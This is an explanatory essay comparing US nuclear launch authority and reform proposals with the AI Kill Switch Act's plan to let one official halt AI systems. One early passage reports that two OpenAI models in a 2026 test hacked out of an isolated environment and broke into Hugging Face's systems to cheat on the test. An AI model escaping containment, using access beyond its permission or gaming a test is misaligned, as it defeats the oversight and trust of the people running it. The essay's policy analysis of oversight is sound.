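# One Official or Several: What the Nuclear Launch Debate Suggests About Who Should Be Able to Halt AI

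## Why compare halting AI with launching nuclear weapons?

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat in the US House of Representatives, sponsors two bills about who may give an order with very large consequences. One would forbid the president to use nuclear weapons before an adversary has, unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized the strike. The other, the AI Kill Switch Act of July 2026, would allow the secretary of homeland security, after consulting two other officials, to order a company to slow or shut down one of its most powerful AI systems. Lieu would thus give a single official the decision to halt an AI system, although he would take the decision to use nuclear weapons first away from a single official. Critics have argued for decades that someone besides the president should have to agree to a nuclear launch. A similar question now is whether one official or several should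 decide if the government has to stop AI systems, perhaps across the whole country.

The president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. This power, usually called sole authority, rests largely on policy tradition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. Lieu and Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts have sponsored a bill to limit it since at least January 2017. In *Congressman Lieu, Senator Markey Introduce the Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), Lieu argued that the founders' system of checks and balances should apply to a threat that could end civilization. In the Office of Sen. Edward Markey's *Bill would prevent any American president from launching a nuclear first strike* (2023), he said more bluntly that "no one person should have the ability to launch a war" on that scale. The findings in the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use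 of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025) include the same idea, along with the point that the Constitution lets only Congress declare war. Lieu introduced the House version a day after Markey introduced the Senate's. The bill tracker wtfvote.us, in *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), lists no step for the House bill beyond referral to two committees.

The AI bill is newer and has better prospects. Lieu introduced it on July 23, 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the secretary to consult the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, but would not require the consent of either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic* (2026) reported that the bill was still in the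 House Homeland Security Committee in late November. By then House Democrats had elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post, and he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended.

Whether the two positions are consistent depends on which of Lieu's arguments against sole nuclear authority matters most. If the main objection is constitutional, it may apply only to war, because the Constitution reserves declarations of war to Congress and has no similar clause about shutting down a company's software. If the main objection is that no single person should hold so much power, it is harder to see why it wouldn't also apply to the secretary of homeland security, at least once a halt is large enough to disrupt hospitals or banks.

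There are ways to reconcile the two proposals. The nuclear bill lets the president retaliate without Congress once senior officials have confirmed a nuclear attack, so Lieu already accepts that one person may decide when time is short. The government can also lift a halt, while nobody can call back a launched warhead. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) does not mention nuclear launch. It compares the proposed power to emergency switches in factories and subways, and to government recalls of contaminated food and defective cars. A halt that works like a product recall would hardly need an act of Congress each time, but the comparison seems too small if a halt could stop a large part of the economy in an afternoon.

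### Why the question became practical in 2026

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used an export-control order against two models from the AI company Anthropic, and Anthropic took both offline for all its customers. Less than six weeks after this government halt, on July 21, Anthropic's rival OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had got out of control during a test, the kind of event that might call for another halt.

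The July incident began in an environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Fortune (2026) reported that the models hacked their way out and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models, to cheat on the test. Lieu thought the incident was more worrying because the models had no malice and were only trying to complete the task.

Lieu's office gave both events as reasons for the bill in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), but each also complicates the case for it. The June order showed that the government could already get a model switched off, though Lieu complained that officials had to improvise with a trade law not written for AI emergencies. The July breach started inside a company's own test, and Broadband Breakfast pointed out that the bill's emergency power excludes events in structured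 testing. Roll Call (2026) noted when the bill appeared that Congress had not agreed on any federal framework for AI.

Much of the public discussion has concerned whether AI should have an off switch at all, and there is wide agreement that it should. President Trump, asked in April whether AI needs a kill switch, answered that "there should be" one, according to the Future of Life Institute's *FLI's President and CEO on Trump's support for an AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. But voters can want a switch without having a view on who should control it. Peter Hall put the technical question to several researchers in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, a September 2026 article for Scientific American. One of them, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, brought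 up the human side, saying that people would have to decide when to use the switch, possibly before they had all the information.

### Four ways to arrange the authority

The nuclear debate offers a vocabulary for this, and four arrangements cover most of what people have proposed.

Under *sole authority*, one official may lawfully give the order without anyone else's agreement. The standard example is the president's power to order a nuclear strike. *End the Nuclear Monarchy*, from the advocacy group Council for Livable World, emphasizes that the president need not even ask for advice.

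*Concurrence* means that a second person or body must agree before an order takes effect. Lieu and Markey's bill would require it for nuclear first use, with Congress as the second body.

*Consultation* is weaker because the official must hear others first but can still give the order if they disagree. The AI Kill Switch Act requires only consultation, so the homeland security secretary could go ahead even if the commerce secretary and the intelligence director both objected.

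Under *ratification*, the order takes effect at once and lapses unless others approve it within a set time. For example, an official might shut down a model on Monday, and the order would expire on Friday unless a panel voted to keep it. The AI Kill Switch Act also allows review after the fact, but under the Act the order stands until the company persuades the secretary or a federal court to undo it.

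The arrangements differ in what happens when the other people cannot be reached. Under sole authority, their absence changes nothing. Under consultation, the official may lose time, or may act anyway and face a legal challenge later, but nobody holds a veto. Concurrence is the strictest, because silence has the same effect as a refusal and no order is given. Under ratification, the order takes effect without anyone else's help but expires after a few days. The choice of arrangement therefore also determines what happens by default when communications fail or a committee cannot make up its mind. Under concurrence, that default prevents a nuclear first strike, but it leaves the AI running when an official wants to halt it.

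These definitions describe legal power, and practice can differ from them. Consultation comes close to concurrence if the official would never dare to overrule the people consulted. Concurrence is a weaker check than it seems if the second person owes their job to the first, as a cabinet secretary does to the president. People lower down may stall or refuse to carry out an order even where the law gives them no say in whether it is wise.

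### How far a halt reaches

A halt here means a government order to stop AI systems from running or being offered, and the stakes depend greatly on its scope.

The narrowest scope is a single model. The June order came close to this, as it covered two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and left Anthropic's other products alone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred access only by foreign nationals, but the company had to disable the models for everyone to be sure of complying.

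A halt may also affect only one company. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would go to the company where the dangerous event occurred, so a single order could not halt other companies' systems.

A nationwide halt covers every AI system of a given class in the country, such as all frontier models (the most capable ones at a given time), whoever runs them. The AI Kill Switch Act does not directly provide for this. On a plain reading, the secretary would have to find that a qualifying event had occurred at each company and then issue each one a separate order.

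A halt is also much harder to carry out. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organization RAND, told Hall that cutting off an AI system locally is probably as trivial as unplugging a cable, while doing so worldwide is close to impossible. A nationwide halt falls between the two. The large commercial models run in data centers whose owners the government can find and instruct, but anyone can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines. In *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), an interview that Lieu's office republished, Lieu acknowledged that the bill as written does not cover open-weight models. A nationwide halt would therefore probably stop the hosted systems first and leave an unknown number of private copies running.

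Whether one official or several should be able to halt AI depends partly on how much the order would stop. Switching off one model for a weekend inconveniences its customers, who can often use a competitor's model instead. A nationwide halt would stop the competitors' models too, which makes it the closest to a nuclear launch in the size of the decision. People might accept an arrangement for the smaller order but not for the larger one.

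### Two ways to get it wrong

An *unneeded halt* is one that an official orders when the danger is absent or too small to justify it. A *missed halt* is a failure to halt when the danger is real. This includes halting too late, so an official who hesitates for three days before ordering a halt may still have made this error.

Both definitions depend on the actual danger, regardless of what the official knew at the time. A careful official with bad information can order an unneeded halt, and a careless one can make the right decision by luck. The distinction between error and carelessness matters because institutions tend to judge officials by outcomes, which gives them a reason to fear one error more than the other.

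Even afterwards, it may be hard to tell which error, if any, occurred. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick rescinded the June order on June 30, after Anthropic had added safeguards. People who thought the danger was serious could take the new safeguards as proof that the halt had worked, while those who thought it was slight could reply that Anthropic might have added them with the models still running.

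An unneeded AI halt corresponds to a nuclear launch without good cause, and a missed halt to a failure to launch when one was necessary. For first use, reformers fear the needless launch far more, and requiring a second person's agreement is a natural defense against it. There is no similar consensus about which error is worse with AI. An unneeded halt hurts operations and competitiveness, and it could disrupt critical infrastructure that depends on the system. A missed halt might do little harm, or it might allow a catastrophe. Anyone who wants several officials to agree before a halt assumes, at least implicitly, that needless halts are the bigger worry. Giving the decision to one official makes more sense if the bigger worry is delay.

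### The standing of the comparison

The comparison with nuclear launch is an aid to reasoning. No law or official doctrine adopts it, and direct comparisons between the two decisions are rare and mostly address a slightly different question. Slashdot summarized a proposal to require several parties to approve risky AI training before it proceeds at scale. Its proponents likened this to permissive action links, the locks that keep one rogue person from firing a nuclear weapon. That is a check on starting something, and starting AI training resembles a launch much more than halting AI does. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* takes the Moscow–Washington hotline as its model for an international shutdown system, with regular drills in which all advanced AI services would go offline for five minutes. The hotline lets governments warn each other, but it does not settle who in each capital may give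 the order.

The nuclear case is still useful because it shares several features with a large AI halt. In both, one official could face a decision of national importance with little time and incomplete evidence, and both acting and waiting could be disastrous. The United States has faced this problem with nuclear weapons since the 1940s, so people have had time to propose remedies and find fault with them. The most obvious difference is that a launch order starts something irreversible, whereas the June halt was over in 18 days. Readers who think this difference is decisive will give the nuclear debate little weight when considering who should be able to halt AI, though it may still help them work out how an order could fail.

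Lieu and Markey have linked AI with nuclear launch. In September 2026 they urged President Trump to seek a commitment from China that humans will keep control of launch decisions, as The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026) reported. Their letter concerned whether a machine might ever launch a weapon by itself, not how many people should have to agree to a launch.

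## How does a US president order a nuclear strike, and why does one person decide?

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began in August 1945, after the first bomb had fallen, as a way to stop further bombing. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project that built the bomb, wrote the order to attack Japanese cities, and Secretary of War Henry Stimson approved it on July 25. President Harry Truman let the plan go ahead but never approved the order in writing, according to The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman*. Groves later called Truman's decision "one of noninterference." The only formal requirement for anyone else's agreement was in the Quebec Agreement of 1943. It barred the United States and Britain from using the bomb against a third country without each other's consent, so the only atomic attacks in history required the agreement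 of two governments.

On August 10, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. Army Chief of Staff George Marshall replied that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President." Truman told the cabinet the same day that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people too horrible and disliked killing "all those kids." Japan had offered to surrender that morning, which probably affected the timing of his order.

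A year later, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new civilian commission in charge of making and keeping the weapons. The president could direct the commission to give weapons to the military for any use the president considered necessary for national defense. The Act did not specify who could order a strike, but the military could not carry one out until the president had weapons transferred to it.

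In May 1948, Army Secretary Kenneth Royall pointed out that the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, might use atomic weapons on their own initiative, or that the decision might belong to the president or another part of the government. He wanted this settled so that officials would know who was in charge if a sudden attack came. Truman had already made up his mind. In July he told his defense secretary that he did not intend to have "some dashing lieutenant colonel" decide when to drop an atomic bomb, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

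The written rule came that September in NSC-30, a policy paper of the National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and military affairs. Paragraph 13 gives the president "the decision as to the employment of atomic weapons in the event of war," to be made "when he considers such decision to be required." It does not require him to consult anyone. The paper left open whether the United States would use atomic weapons at all, because its drafters thought nobody could foresee the circumstances of a future war.

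NSC-30 was a directive with no statute behind it. In November 1950 Truman's White House announced that "by law" only the president could authorize use of the bomb, but there was no such law. Today the president's authority is usually justified on constitutional grounds. The Congressional Research Service, which prepares analysis for Congress, regards it as inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. That argument appeared only after Truman had established the practice, which he did because he feared what the military might do.

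US allies kept asking for a say in the decision to use nuclear weapons. When British Prime Minister Clement Attlee sought a written promise of consultation in December 1950, Truman said only that he wanted to keep him informed. Later agreements went further but always allowed exceptions. Under guidelines that NATO approved in 1962, the United States and Britain would consult the other members about nuclear use "if time permits."

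### When commanders could decide too

Truman let the military hold no more than nine complete nuclear weapons. By the time his successor, Dwight Eisenhower, left office in 1961, the military held about 90% of a much larger arsenal, and some commanders had permission to use nuclear weapons without asking the president first.

In 1956, Eisenhower allowed air defense forces to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking the United States. He later issued broader instructions, which stayed secret until 2001. According to *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001), the heads of the bomber force and of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, among others, could order nuclear strikes if Soviet or Chinese forces attacked the United States or major US forces abroad and there was no time or no way to reach the president.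 The permission lasted only until somebody could reach the president or a successor.

The purpose was to ensure that the country "could not be caught by surprise," according to the National Security Archive's (2025) history of the president's emergency briefcase. In the 1950s, early warning barely existed and communications were poor. If only one person can order retaliation, an enemy may be able to prevent it by killing that person or cutting the telephone lines.

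Eisenhower knew that the remedy had its own dangers. He thought that delegating the decision to a local commander would be "getting pretty far out," and wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the instructions. But the instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on US forces overseas. If Soviet tanks had overrun those forces in West Germany, the American commander in Europe could have started a nuclear war. McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's national security adviser, warned in January 1961 that a subordinate who could not reach Kennedy might do that. Until 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack, even if only one of the two countries was responsible. President Johnson revised those orders after every adviser at a meeting recommended the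 change.

Later presidents took back more of this authority. The last formal delegation, for the air defense of North America, appears to have ended in 1992. General Robert Kehler, who led US nuclear forces from 2011 to 2013, told the Federation of American Scientists that officials had gradually concluded "the risks outweighed the benefits." Better warning and communications had also made delegation less necessary.

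Legally, this delegation was consistent with sole authority, because the commanders acted with the president's permission. In practice, it meant that several people could each start a nuclear war without the others. Critics who want more than one person involved in a launch are instead asking for concurrence, where several people have to agree and any of them can block the launch. Any proposal to let "several officials" halt AI systems is similarly ambiguous, because it could mean that each official can order a halt alone or that they must all agree.

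### From warning to launch

The details of the launch procedure are among the government's most closely kept secrets, so public accounts rely on official handbooks and the recollections of former officers. Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, distinguishes cases where the military wakes up the president from cases where the president wakes up the military. Planners designed the procedure mainly for the first kind, in which the military alerts the president to a missile attack.

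Satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. Ground stations would pass the data to the North American air defense command in Colorado, to Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs the nuclear forces, and to a command center in the Pentagon. The president could hear of a possible attack within minutes of the launch. A missile from Russia takes around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine close to the US coast might take half that. Ground radars, which provide an independent check, would pick up long-range missiles about 10 minutes into their flight, so a president in a hurry might decide before the radar data came in.

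Officers would next connect the president to an emergency conference with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the head of Strategic Command. These three can only advise the president. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) recounts that General Mark Milley, when he was chairman, described himself as in the "chain of communication" but not in the chain of command. A president who wanted advice might not get any. In exercises and in real alerts over launches by North Korea and other countries, key advisers often did not get word in time, and sometimes none of them joined the call, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*.

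If the president wanted to consider a nuclear strike, the command center would open a formal decision conference. A military aide always stays near the president with a briefcase, the "football," which holds communications equipment and a book of prepared strikes. Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense to use quickly, and a former aide to Bill Clinton compared the simplified list to a "Denny's breakfast menu." The president could instead wait for an incoming attack to land or ask for a new plan, though planners would have time to put together only a small strike. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information, review the options and choose.

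To order a strike, the president proves his or her identity to the command center with a code from a plastic card known as the "biscuit." The card does not unlock any weapons. The command center sends the unlock codes with the order, in an encrypted message of about 150 characters that also contains the chosen plan and the launch time. It could send the message within a minute, and the crews would receive it seconds later.

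The crews then take sealed codes from a safe and compare them with those in the message. Land-based missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the order arrived, while submarines would need about 15 minutes. By these estimates, the first missiles could be in the air roughly three minutes after the president finished speaking.

The steps are much the same if the president contacts the military first, but there is no deadline because no missile is approaching. Kehler expects that officers at the command center would ask what was going on and bring in senior officials before sending any orders.

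### Two people to launch, one to decide

Below the president, the military tries never to leave a nuclear weapon in the hands of one person. Its two-person rule is meant to prevent mistakes or unauthorized acts by anyone acting alone, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*. At missile sites, two officers have to turn separate keys placed too far apart for one person to turn both in time. On a submarine, a launch reportedly takes four people, including the captain.

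Coded locks, called permissive action links, are a second safeguard. In Truman's day anyone who had a bomb could set it off, which is why he worried about who kept them. Since the 1960s, these locks have let the military hold weapons it cannot use without a code from higher authority. Kos and Gibbons say such measures aim to solve the "always-never" dilemma: the president must always be able to use the weapons, and they must never go off otherwise.

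The voting system for land-based missiles handles both halves of that dilemma by making it hard for a few people to launch without permission or to block a launch that the president wants. Five crews of two officers each look after a squadron of 50 missiles, and it takes the votes of two crews to launch. One crew that has gone rogue or misread a message cannot fire the missiles by itself. If three crews refuse a genuine order, the votes of the other two will still launch the missiles.

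Under the two-person rule, the second officer helps confirm that an order is genuine and carry it out, but has no say in whether the strike is a good idea. The rule is therefore not concurrence in the sense used here. The historian Alex Wellerstein argues in *The President and the Bomb* (2016) that the whole point of the system is to make sure that the president, and only the president, can authorize nuclear war. In his view, people get the system backwards when they ask why a rule that applies to a missile crew doesn't apply to the president.

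### Refusing an unlawful order

Military law requires officers to obey a launch order unless it is illegal, in which case they must refuse it. A nuclear strike has to satisfy the same law of armed conflict as any other attack. It must serve a military purpose, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to what it achieves. Kehler told senators in 2017 that the US military "does not blindly follow orders," according to the record in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019). General John Hyten, a later head of Strategic Command, said that officers who received an illegal order would offer the president legal ways to reach the same objective. The Congressional Research Service likewise thinks legal doubts are more likely to change the order than lead to outright refusal.

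Very few people would be in a position to object. Officers at the command center and the head of Strategic Command would know whether an attack was under way, but a crew in an underground bunker would know almost nothing about why the order was given. Feaver testified that subordinates presume an order is legal if it comes through the proper channels. Military lawyers also review the prepared strikes in advance, which would probably make it harder to object if the president chose one of them.

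The law leaves a lot of room for judgment, especially in wartime. Greg Weaver, a former Joint Staff official, told the Federation of American Scientists that a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians, for example, could count as proportionate if it would save 170 million Americans, provided somebody could show that it would. An officer would have to judge such a claim in minutes and at great personal risk, because disobeying a lawful order can bring five years in prison in peacetime and the death penalty in war.

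The duty to refuse unlawful orders does not cover a strike that is lawful but reckless. In 1973 Major Harold Hering asked how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president, and he lost his job for asking. Wellerstein's explanation is that if officers questioned orders on such grounds, enemies might doubt that the United States would ever carry out its threats.

Kehler's assurances are most convincing for an order given without warning when there is no crisis, because officers would have time and an obvious reason to ask questions. Weaver is not very worried about that case either. He is more concerned about a president who becomes erratic during a war, when nearly any order has some military rationale, and he thinks there is little protection against that. Senior officials have occasionally tried to add their own check, but they had no legal power to stop an order.

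### The case for a single decider

The oldest argument for sole authority is civilian control of the military. At the 2017 hearing, Senator Bob Corker, the committee's Republican chairman, said that the use of nuclear weapons must be subject to political control, which is why no general, admiral or defense secretary can order it. This is a good reason to keep the decision away from generals, but not to give it to only one civilian. In retaliation, there may be time to reach only one civilian, so the president is the natural choice. The argument is much weaker for first use, because members of Congress are civilians too. Requiring their approval would give generals no new power, while relying on generals to refuse a bad order does give them some.

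A president deciding alone may also have less control than the formal rule implies. The president depends on the military for information, which gives it enormous influence, according to *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The military had similar influence over the choice of targets. When officers briefed Richard Nixon on the war plan, the smallest attack he was offered used 1,750 nuclear weapons. He signed a directive in 1974 calling for limited options, but Kos and Gibbons found that the military resisted such requests for years.

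The most common defense of sole authority today is the need for speed. Senator Benjamin Cardin, the senior Democrat at the hearing, attributed the system partly to "the law of physics," since a 30-minute missile flight leaves no time to convene the cabinet or Congress. This is a powerful argument for sole authority over retaliation if the United States has to fire before the enemy's missiles land, but it may not have to. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that a president can "ride out" an attack and strike back with the forces that survive, and the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that presidents need not rely on launching under attack. Waiting is risky, though, because the attack could destroy the land-based missiles and damage the communications a president needs to order any response, and the survivors might have trouble assembling a second decision-maker. Speed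 is therefore still a good reason for sole authority in retaliation, but a less absolute one than the 30-minute figure suggests.

Speed matters much less for first use, because the president usually chooses the moment. The exception is a strike to prevent an attack that is about to happen. Feaver described such a case to PBS, in which advisers wake the president and warn that unless the United States acts now, another country will launch a missile that could devastate Los Angeles. A US strike would count as first use if the enemy had not yet used a nuclear weapon, but the time to decide might be as short as in retaliation. A reform that treats first use differently needs a rule for this case.

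Supporters of sole authority also argue that it makes deterrence more credible. Kehler told the senators that deterrence is an adversary's belief that it cannot achieve its objectives, will suffer unacceptable consequences if it tries, or both. If two people have to agree on retaliation, one of them may be dead, unreachable or unwilling, and an enemy might hope for that or try to cause it. This seems a strong objection to requiring concurrence for retaliation, where even a small doubt about the response could matter.

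The threat to use nuclear weapons first is a separate matter. The United States has never promised not to do so, partly to reassure allies that it might use them if an enemy inflicted extreme damage without nuclear weapons. Some participants in a CSIS discussion on limits to launch authority worried that added complexity and uncertainty would weaken both deterrence and this reassurance. Requiring a vote in Congress would surely make the threat less believable. But an enemy already has reason to doubt that a president would start a nuclear war on another country's behalf, and the United States has other ways to respond. When Vladimir Putin threatened to use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine in October 2022, Washington said it would answer with conventional forces. The loss of credibility would probably be real but modest, and it has to be weighed against the danger of a mistaken first strike.

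The remaining argument is that one elected person should be clearly accountable for the decision. Wellerstein notes that elections are technically the check on presidential power, so voters should not choose someone they don't trust with the weapons. The Federation of American Scientists objects on similar grounds to giving an unelected official an effective veto. No other elected body could act in time to order retaliation, so in that case the president has the best democratic claim to decide. Congress also has a claim when there is time to ask it, although it would be harder to hold any one of its 535 members responsible for the result. Elections are also a crude safeguard, because voters have many other issues to weigh and cannot undo a launch. In a 2023 poll, 61% of Americans said they were uncomfortable with the president having sole authority.

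The accountability argument fits the AI Kill Switch Act least well. The president appoints the homeland security secretary, who would order a halt under the bill, so voters could hold the secretary to account only through the president.

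## What reforms would require someone else to agree?

Reformers have proposed giving Congress, cabinet officers, the vice president, a few congressional leaders or even Supreme Court justices a veto over the first use of nuclear weapons. Nearly all of these proposals would still let the president answer a nuclear attack alone. Some would ask those who must agree to judge whether the strike is a good idea, while others would ask them only to confirm that the order is genuine and legal.

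The idea is much older than the current bills. In 1972 the Senate voted 68 to 10 against Senator William Fulbright's proposal to forbid nuclear first use without a declaration of war or congressional approval, according to *Unchecked and Unbalanced* (2018) by Robert Singh, a professor of politics at Birkbeck, University of London. Singh adds that Congress held no hearings on launch authority between 1976 and 2017. Among the other nuclear powers, Britain, France and North Korea also concentrate the decision heavily, while China, India, Israel and Pakistan make it more collectively.

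### Congress

The Markey–Lieu bill would bar federal spending on any first-use nuclear strike that Congress had not expressly authorized in a declaration of war. An ordinary declaration of war would not be enough. Congress has already paid for the missiles and the crews, so the ban would act mainly as a legal prohibition and give officers a clear reason to refuse the order. Congress last declared war in 1942 and has never voted in advance for a nuclear strike.

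Under the U.S. Senate version, a nuclear strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed to the president a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. This gives the two officials a small role even in retaliation, because the president could not lawfully strike back without Congress until they had confirmed the attack. The bill names no stand-in for either official, though an attack on Washington might kill one of them.

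Six senators joined Markey when he introduced the current bill in January 2025. The version in the 2017–2019 Congress had 13 co-sponsors in the Senate and 81 in the House, only one of them a Republican. Markey has also drafted the same restriction as an amendment to the annual defense bill, titled *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (U.S. Senate, 2025). The House bill has not left committee, and Dumbacher thinks it is unlikely to move forward in the current political climate. Even if both chambers passed it, the president could veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds majorities in both chambers to override.

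### Cabinet officers

In 2017 the national security scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed adding two cabinet officers to the launch procedure. The defense secretary would certify that the order was valid, meaning it came from the president, and the attorney general would certify that it was legal. Either could name a deputy to do this. The requirement would not apply "under conditions of enemy attack."

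Singh supports this plan, which a president could adopt by executive order or Congress could impose by law. He stresses that the two officials would not be approving the strike, and might certify an order they both thought unwise. The plan therefore requires concurrence only on a narrow question. It might stop an impostor or an illegal order, but it would not stop a president from ordering a strike that was lawful but reckless. It would still help officers further down the chain of command, because the attorney general would judge the strike's legality before the order reached them.

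Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, proposed a simpler version in May 2025. *The Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would require the president to decide that a first strike was in the country's best interests, and the defense secretary to certify to five congressional leaders that the decision was "valid and legal." The secretary would have to do this within the seven days before the strike, but could do it only minutes before the launch. The congressional leaders would learn of the plan but would have no vote on it.

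Peters (2026), in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*, calls the requirement "a basic safeguard" rather than an onerous hurdle. It may be too weak, since one official would judge both the order's origin and its legality, and the bill does not require a lawyer to review the order. The bill has not left committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 3564 (119th) Bill Overview*.

### The vice president and congressional leaders

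Some reformers want the second person to be an elected official. *Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Jonas and McWhorter, 2023) describes several such plans. In one, the military command center would carry out a first strike only if the vice president and the Speaker of the House both agreed that the order was valid and legal. These two are next in line for the presidency, so they might one day have to make the decision themselves.

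Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution suggested a panel of six congressional leaders: the Speaker, the president pro tempore of the Senate, and the majority and minority leaders of both chambers. A simple majority could approve a strike, so the panel could still act if one or two members were out of reach. He also raised the possibility of requiring approval from at least two Supreme Court justices. Jonas and McWhorter reject this because judges have no military expertise and are used to taking months to decide cases. Justices who had approved a strike would also have to withdraw from any lawsuit about it.

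David Jonas, a former general counsel of the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads, and fellow lawyer Bryn McWhorter would require the vice president and the defense secretary to agree. The vice president is the only other nationally elected official, and the secretary has military advisers and lawyers at hand. They leave out the attorney general because that official has little to do with daily military affairs, and the Speaker of the House because they fear leaks and partisan bargaining.

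Their plan requires more of the second person than the certification plans do. The vice president and the secretary would help decide whether the United States should use nuclear weapons at all, and could refuse simply because they thought it a mistake. Once they had agreed, the president alone would choose the size and type of the strike. Excluding them from that choice is odd, because someone might accept the use of one small weapon on a naval base but be horrified by an attack on a dozen cities.

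### Consultation without a veto

Ernest Moniz and Sam Nunn, co-chairs of the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, focus on how a president reaches a launch decision. According to the group's *NTI Releases New Legal Analysis*, they recommend better planning and procedures inside the executive branch, and procedures for consulting and briefing Congress. They criticize the present system for "favoring speed over consultation and deliberation" and propose changes to nuclear forces and policy that would give American and Russian leaders more than minutes to decide.

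In another version of consultation, members of Congress and outside experts would work through possible scenarios long before a crisis. Jonas and McWhorter object that consultation can't serve as a backstop if the president is free to ignore the advice, and that presidents are already expected to ask for it. Consultation is indeed useless against a president who has stopped listening, but it could help one who is badly informed or rushed, which may be the more common danger. It also raises few constitutional problems, and a president could begin it without waiting for Congress.

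More time to decide would help under any of these arrangements. Former defense secretary William Perry and the analyst Tom Collina propose taking land-based missiles off alert, so that no president could fire them within minutes in response to a false alarm. Greg Weaver, the former Joint Staff official, told the Federation of American Scientists that this could backfire. He said the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after maintenance, and that in a crisis each side might race to ready its missiles first.

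### Where first use ends and retaliation begins

The proposals would let the president respond alone if an enemy has already used nuclear weapons, but would require someone else to agree if no one has. The drafts differ on how to treat cases between a clear attack and a clear first strike.

| Situation | Markey–Lieu bill | Peters bill | Jonas and McWhorter's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials confirm a nuclear explosion on US soil | President alone | President alone | President alone |
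| A nuclear missile is on its way but has not landed | Unclear | President alone | President alone |
| Intelligence suggests that an enemy is about to launch a nuclear attack | Congress must authorize | Defense secretary must certify | President alone, if the evidence is "convincing" |
| An enemy has attacked the US with chemical or biological weapons | Congress must authorize | Defense secretary must certify | President alone, by implication |
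| Congress has declared war without mentioning nuclear weapons | Congress must authorize the strike too | President alone | Vice president and defense secretary must agree |

The Markey–Lieu bill requires confirmation that there "has been a nuclear strike," but leaves unclear whether a missile in flight counts. The Council for a Livable World, which supports the bill, says it would not restrict a response to a nuclear attack. If the bill does require a detonation first, it would in effect end the option of launching on warning, which some reformers would welcome and most military planners would not.

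Peters's exception for incoming missiles is much broader than it needs to be. It applies when early-warning systems detect any missile, nuclear or not, heading for the United States or an ally. The bill counts every NATO member as an ally, so a single conventional missile fired at Turkey would seem to free the president from the certification requirement. A false alarm might too. Peters concedes that some critics think the exception weakens the bill too much, and its wording gives them good reason to think so.

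The exception for an imminent attack in Jonas and McWhorter's draft has a similar weakness. It does not say who judges whether the evidence is convincing, so presumably the president does, and an impulsive president might find thin evidence convincing. But without the exception, a president could have to wait for Congress while an enemy fueled its missiles. The Federation of American Scientists expects officials to argue over these boundaries during a crisis, which could delay an order and confuse the people carrying it out.

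### Can Congress limit the commander in chief?

Singh concludes that no method of sharing first-use decisions with Congress is both constitutional and practical. On the constitutional question, he distinguishes starting a war from running one. The delegates who wrote the Constitution in 1787 changed Congress's power from "making" war to "declaring" it. They also dropped language from the Articles of Confederation, the country's previous charter, that had let Congress direct military operations. Singh infers that the president controls operations, including the choice among existing weapons. Congress can refuse to pay for a weapon, as it did when George W. Bush's administration wanted research on a nuclear "earth penetrator," but it is much less clear that Congress can tell a president when to use a weapon it has already bought.

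Other scholars read the Constitution differently. Saikrishna Prakash argues that Congress has complete power over the military, and that the president's command covers only what Congress has not specifically directed. In the 1980s, Allan Ides argued that even a total ban on first use would be constitutional because presidents command the forces that Congress chooses to create. The findings in the Markey–Lieu bill rely on a different argument, that a nuclear first strike is itself a major act of war, so only Congress may authorize it.

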